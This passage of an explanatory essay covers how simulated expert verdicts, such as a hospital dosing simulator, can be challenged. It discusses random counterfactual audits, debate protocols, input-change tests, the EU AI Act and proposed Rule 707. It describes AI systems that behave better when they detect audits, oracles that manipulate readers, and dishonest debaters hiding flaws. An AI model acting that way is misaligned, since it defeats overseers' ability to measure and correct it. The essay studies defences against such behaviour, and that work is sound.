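The question of authority arises most directly in court, because a judge's ruling binds people who disagree with it. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should assess a machine judge by its output. If software were secure against tampering and could write opinions that regularly beat those of human judges in a persuasiveness competition, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement produced the opinions. We can't inspect a human judge's thought process either, and we rely largely on the reasons she writes down.

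Volokh's proposal avoids Dworkin's objection because the machine doesn't have to imitate a particular judge, so nobody has to claim that Judge Smith "would have" ruled this way. But persuasiveness is a risky standard, because training can make wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. An opinion-writing competition could likewise reward convincing but wrong opinions unless the evaluators had enough time and expertise to check the facts and the law.

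Critics also think courts may owe people more than a good opinion. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman warn that machine adjudication could make the law harder to understand and alienate people from a legal system in which fewer of them take part. The losing side may also want a decision from someone who can be questioned or removed from office. A machine has no career or reputation to lose, so responsibility has to fall on the court that uses it or the company that supplies it. When the company updates the model, the outcomes of thousands of cases may change at once.

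Some of these objections would lose force if a legislature openly adopted machine judges, with a right of appeal to a person. The machines' authority would then come from the statute, just as the simulated overseer's would come from the hospital's rule. Volokh's test could help a legislature decide whether to grant that authority, but software wouldn't gain it just by passing the test. Legislators could also reasonably reserve some powers for people, even if machines would use them more accurately.

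Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A recital to the Act also states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

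A simulator can't be one of the two people who confirm a match, even if it perfectly predicts what both would say. It could still sort the matches so that they see the doubtful ones first. The same division of work would suit the night ward. The simulator could choose which doses are worth waking the pharmacist for, and the hospital's rules could list the doses that need her approval whatever it predicts.

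## How can a simulated verdict be challenged?

A doctor who disagrees with the pharmacist can ask for her reasons, tell her about a test result she hasn't seen, and ask her to think again. If the ward staff act on a simulated verdict instead, nobody made the judgement or has to defend it, so the hospital needs other ways to check whether the verdict should stand.

### Grounds for a challenge

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence for a conclusion doesn't support it in this case, though the conclusion may still be true. In his usual example, an object looks red to you. If a reliable friend tells you it is white, you have a rebutting defeater. If you learn that red lamps are shining on it, you have an undercutting one, because a white object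 would also look red under those lamps.

The two kinds of challenge have different effects on the ward. Of the doses above the normal maximum, 20% are sound, and the simulator's approval raises the probability that a dose is sound to 47%. Suppose a blood test then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the dose is unsound as if it is sound. The probability drops to 9%, which is still higher than it would be without the approval. Now suppose that, instead of a blood test, a clerk notices that the simulator received another patient's chart. The approval is then no evidence about the dose, and the probability returns to 20%. The clerk can make this challenge without knowing any pharmacology, but a doctor who wants to rebut the verdict has to know something about the dose.

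Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, listed six critical questions to ask when relying on an expert's opinion. Is she a credible expert? Is this her field? What exactly did she assert? Is she trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does she have evidence? For Walton, an expert's word creates a presumption in favour of a claim, and the presumption lapses if someone asks one of these questions and gets no good answer.

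The expert asserts nothing in a simulated verdict, so a challenger has to ask how the simulator is connected to her, beginning with which expert it simulates. The hospital may say "our pharmacist" when the simulator is a general model instructed to answer as an experienced pharmacist would. Even a model trained on 12,000 decisions recorded under her name may partly simulate someone else, for instance if a deputy used her login during her holidays.

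The record itself may be a poor guide. If the hospital changed its antibiotic guidelines a year ago, she was applying the old ones for three of the four years. She may also have given some of the 10,500 approvals on busy mornings, clicking through the list without considering each case carefully.

A simulated verdict can also be challenged on the evidence the simulator was given. The pharmacist would have seen that the patient was about to have dialysis, but the simulator has only the fields that the software sends it. A nurse can check for missing information at three in the morning by comparing the input with the chart.

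A large record may contain few cases like the one in dispute. If only 14 of 12,000 recorded decisions concerned newborn babies, even a simulator that matched the expert on all 14 could easily be wrong about the next one.

Finally, a challenger should ask whether the dose reached the ward because it scored well in the simulator. A dose that the AI picked from 500 candidates for its simulated score is more likely to owe that score to a simulator error than a dose it proposed on its first attempt. The nurse can't tell the two apart by looking at them. Only the hospital can answer, and only if it has logged the number of candidates along with the model's version, training data and input.

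### Random audits after the decision

Most of these questions give reasons to doubt the simulator but don't show how often it is wrong. An audit can measure that, but only if the hospital chooses the cases properly. Suppose the pharmacist reviews only the recommendations made on Tuesday nights, and the hospital trains the dosing AI on her reviews. Nothing in the training discourages mistakes on the other six nights. The AI could learn to give better answers when something in the chart, such as a note from the Tuesday ward round, indicates the day. If it made no mistakes on Tuesdays and was wrong 5% of the time on other nights, the audits would find no errors even though the overall error rate was 4.3%.

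Christiano's remedy is *counterfactual oversight*, which he compares with ordinary machine-learning practice in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The system acts first. Only afterwards does a random draw determine whether a person evaluates that case, and the evaluations then serve as new training data. On the ward, the AI recommends a dose at three and the hospital draws lots at six. The recommendation can't depend on a draw that hasn't happened and that nobody can predict, and the draw takes no account of the recommendation. It follows that

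P(wrong | audited) = P(wrong | not audited)

The equation holds even for a badly trained system, or one that would behave differently if it detected that someone was checking. A continuing random sample also stays current and can expose coincidences in the old training data that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano thinks the full scheme is usually more than developers need, and would be surprised if they ever required a cryptographically secure source of random numbers. He values the scheme as a check that a robust solution exists and takes fairly few resources.

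The equation gives probabilities, so any particular sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. If the simulator were wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random audits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So 300 clean audits rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate much above 1%, but not a lower one. After n clean audits, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/n. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the pharmacist overlooks a fifth of the simulator's mistakes, 300 clean audits only support a limit of about 1.25%. At 100 recommendations a night, an error rate of 1% means 365 mistakes a year.

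Audits will miss almost all rare disasters. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 would kill a patient and the simulator would approve it. Three hundred audits have a 3% chance of including such a case. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the pharmacist would need about 30,000 audits with no such case, or more than eight years of work at ten a night. The hospital can audit a larger share of recommendations for drugs it knows to be dangerous, but a disaster may involve a drug that nobody has classed as dangerous.

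The pharmacist should also give her verdict before she sees the simulator's. Otherwise the simulator's verdict may sway her, and the audit will overstate the simulator's fidelity. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) analysed an extreme form of this problem, in which an AI that only answers questions could gain by manipulating whoever reads the answers. In their design, the AI earns a reward only on random occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what actually happens. On all other occasions people read the answer but the reward is zero, so the AI gains nothing by influencing them.

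A drawback of this design is that the AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, where a published forecast attracted customers and investors. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. Under the experiment's rules, though, if people read a forecast that was exactly right when unread, profits would be 30% higher than it predicted. Likewise, a simulator trained only on the pharmacist's unprompted verdicts would predict those verdicts, but her approvals might be different when its answer is on the screen. The design also needs an outcome that someone can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment on the occasions when the prediction is unread.

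### Two AIs and one question for a human

An audit uses the expert's time on randomly chosen cases, most of which are fine. Another approach is to have a second AI, the critic, look for a fault in the work of the first, the proposer, and to ask the human only about that fault. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) developed this idea for tasks too long for anyone to check, such as a legal contract in which every sentence matters.

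1. The proposer writes out its whole argument, including every intermediate claim. Where a step depends on human judgement, it states what it predicts a human would answer.
2. The critic goes through the argument and either accepts it or marks one claim as false.
3. If the critic marks a claim, a human answers that one question and no other.
4. If the human's answer bears out the prediction, the proposer wins. If it doesn't, the critic wins.

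Suppose the dosing AI draws up a month's treatment plan for a patient with nine medicines, and supports it with 400 claims about what the pharmacist would judge. The critic disputes claim 212, that she would regard a certain drug interaction as minor. The ward phones her to ask about it. If she calls it serious, the whole argument fails, and the ward has had to ask her only one question instead of 400. Neither system gains by misrepresenting her judgement, because the critic can win by disputing any false claim and loses if it disputes a true one.

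The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest proposer needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. Earlier theories of debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. Each side may also question a copy of the other system that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

People don't always give the same answer, so the proposer can predict a probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude badly flawed studies. It excludes one study and predicts a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Measuring that share to within five percentage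 points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 300 raters. One pharmacist can't give 300 independent answers about the same interaction, and a hospital that asked 300 pharmacists would be testing a claim about pharmacists in general rather than about her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human answers needn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. They measure this sensitivity with K. The number of answers is then "constant", but it may still be enormous. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. That comes to about 20 million if K is 1 and the logarithm is natural. Nobody chose these figures for practical use, and a computer-checked version of the proof has different ones.

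The theorem also rests on three strong assumptions, one of which is that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question that arises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, they may also miss the same errors, and the critic's failure to object would then be weak evidence that the proposer is right.

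The human's answer must be reliable too. The proof allows for answers that vary at random, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong about some kinds of question. If the pharmacist wrongly believes that an interaction is harmless, the proposer can rely on her mistake, and the critic gains nothing by objecting because it would lose the appeal.

The argument must also split into steps that a human could check, given enough time. A dishonest proposer may be able to write an argument with a flaw that no honest critic can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The 2023 protocol avoids it by covering only arguments that a patient human could verify in full.

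Appeals to a human are also limited to training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once the systems are in use, people should trust the proposer's output unless the critic objects, without consulting anyone. A hospital that wanted the pharmacist to decide each objection would have to add that rule itself.

### Newer results on debate

Two papers from 2026 show how far the savings could go. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of a million simple logical steps. The proposer writes down the result of every step and the critic names one that it says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to read the step's number, then three more for its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the total is at most

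log₂ s + 3

so a billion steps would take 33 bits. They also prove that no protocol can do much better when the answer depends on all n of its inputs, because the judge must then read more than log₂ n bits. These debaters have unlimited computing power, and each bit records a plain logical fact. If one of the bits were the pharmacist's opinion of an unfamiliar drug interaction, reading it could take her an afternoon.

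In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) return to debaters with realistic limits and a critic that can't see at once where the flaw is. The proposer splits a claim into smaller ones, and the critic either picks one of these to pursue or objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on each of them. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim, and 11 checks would find one about 96% of the time. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rule lets the critic win by pointing out that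 the conclusion could be reversed by a single mistake.

The saving grows when each paper's support also depends on smaller claims. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims three levels down. If each level has the same two-thirds majority, a random path down has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4³) of reaching a false claim, so about 190 tries give a 95% chance of finding one. An earlier protocol covered the same class of problems, but it was reliable only on average over many questions, and the critic's best strategy depended on how the proposer cheated. Under the new rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do essentially better if it uses no information about human judgement except the answers people give, so further progress would need some known structure in those answers.

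Checking random paths through an argument may not save any work when one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, as in dosing. A dose is safe only if it suits the patient's kidneys, the patient has no allergy to it, and it doesn't clash with another drug. Pharmacists are right to reason this way, although Li and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that combines fuzzy judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong. With ten such conditions, each resting on ten more and each of those on another ten, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. If only one is false, a random path finds it once in 1,000 tries on average, which is no better than checking everything. A rule that set the limit at one in four would also make an honest proposer lose.

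The judge may not answer the question put to her, either. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* imagines a debate about what 2 + 2 is. One system answers "4". The other describes a way to greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences might choose the second. A reader objected that she could use the valuable information and still mark "4" as correct. But the post had already pointed out that her choice also trains the system, so she may want to encourage more such answers. The problem should be smaller, according to the post, when the judge sees only one step or chooses from fixed answers. The pharmacist who has to say whether an interaction is minor is in that position. But if she can guess that "serious" will leave a patient in pain until morning, she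 may answer with the patient's pain in mind.

### Changing the input and running the simulator again

One way to test what a simulated verdict depends on is to remove information the expert would need and run the simulator again. This is easy with a simulator, but nobody can make the pharmacist forget a kidney result and judge the same case afresh. Suppose the simulator rejects a dose and its explanation cites failing kidneys. The challenger can delete the kidney results and rerun it. If it still rejects the dose just as confidently, there is reason to doubt that the results had much to do with the verdict. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panel in this way when they hid the names of the AI agents it was scoring.

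The opposite test changes something that should make no difference, such as the order of the medicines or how confidently the AI's explanation is worded. If this turns an approval into a rejection, the challenger has an undercutting defeater. Rewording the question can also expose a misunderstanding, as it did with the average ransom.

These tests need some care. If the kidney results are removed but a note elsewhere in the chart mentions dialysis, the simulator can still infer that the kidneys have failed, and an unchanged verdict would be correct. Some simulators give different answers from one run to the next. One that randomly changes its answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten rewordings, so the challenger should run the original wording several times too. Everyone should agree beforehand on which versions to run, and report all the results, so that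 no one can keep rewording until they get the verdict they want.

A verdict that passes the test responds to the right information, but it may respond in the wrong way. For example, a simulator that had learned to double the dose when the kidneys fail would pass because it reacts strongly to the kidney results, even though the dose would be wrong.

### Challenging machine evidence in court

American courts let parties challenge human experts before a jury hears them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert's opinion must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The same test covers an AI tool that the expert used, but there is a gap when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer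 who tells the court that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin says no rule squarely prevents this.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap by applying the Rule 702 standards to such output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafted the rule, describes the typical witness as someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and doesn't know how it works. The committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements, probably doesn't help. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

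The committee published a first version in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice worried about the effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others warned that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publication, considered the existing rules sufficient. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in its letter, while some litigators warned that judges were already accepting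 AI evidence at face value.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence". The side offering the output would have to notify its opponent and would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Suppose the family of a patient harmed by the antibiotic sues the hospital, and the nurse testifies that the simulator predicted the pharmacist's approval. The draft's explanatory note lists matters for a judge to consider, including whether the training data represented patients like this one and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the family's side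 had access to it. The note also suggests that an opponent might discredit the output by showing earlier inconsistencies, and running the simulator again would be one way to find them.

The family's lawyer should also ask what the hospital is using the prediction to prove. Showing that this pharmacist would have approved the dose requires evidence of fidelity, while showing that the dose was safe requires evidence of accuracy.

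Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 version, but Furman reports that the committee kept the revised draft for further study and would have to publish it for comment again before adopting it. In October 2026 the committee heard from specialists in Boston. The specialists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

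### Which challenges survive the expert's absence

How much of this a hospital can use depends on why the expert is absent.

| Procedure | Too costly to ask every time | Reachable only later | Impossible to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Yes | Yes, but too late for the audited case | Only on old cases kept out of training |
| Debate with appeal to a human | Yes | In training, or if the decision can wait | Only if someone else can judge the disputed step |
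| Changing the input and rerunning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Court-style test of reliability | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence that doesn't need the expert |

When cost is the only obstacle to consulting the expert, the procedures work well together. Random audits measure how often the simulator is wrong, and the critic and the reruns help to choose which other cases to refer to the expert. If the pharmacist is away until six, the ward can still rerun the simulator at three. A verdict that changes between runs is a good reason to hold a dose that can safely wait.

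If she has died, another pharmacist could answer the critic's objections, but the hospital should then say that the judgement on the disputed step is the second pharmacist's.

The hospital can partly test a simulation of an idealised pharmacist who has a month to think. It could give a real pharmacist five minutes on some cases and a full day on others, and check whether the simulator predicts how the extra time changes her verdicts. Success would be encouraging, but it would still be a guess that the simulator is also right about a month. A challenger can also dispute how the ideal is defined, for example by asking why the idealised pharmacist should consult certain trials and not others.

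A challenger has the fewest options with the drug combination that no human understands. A debate helps only if the argument for the combination breaks down into claims that people can judge. The challenger can still change the input and rerun the simulator, or ask what it was trained on. They can also use rebutting defeaters, because these concern the patient and not the expert. If a blood test shows that the combination is damaging the patient's liver, the ward has a reason to stop the drugs even if no pharmacist could have foreseen the damage.
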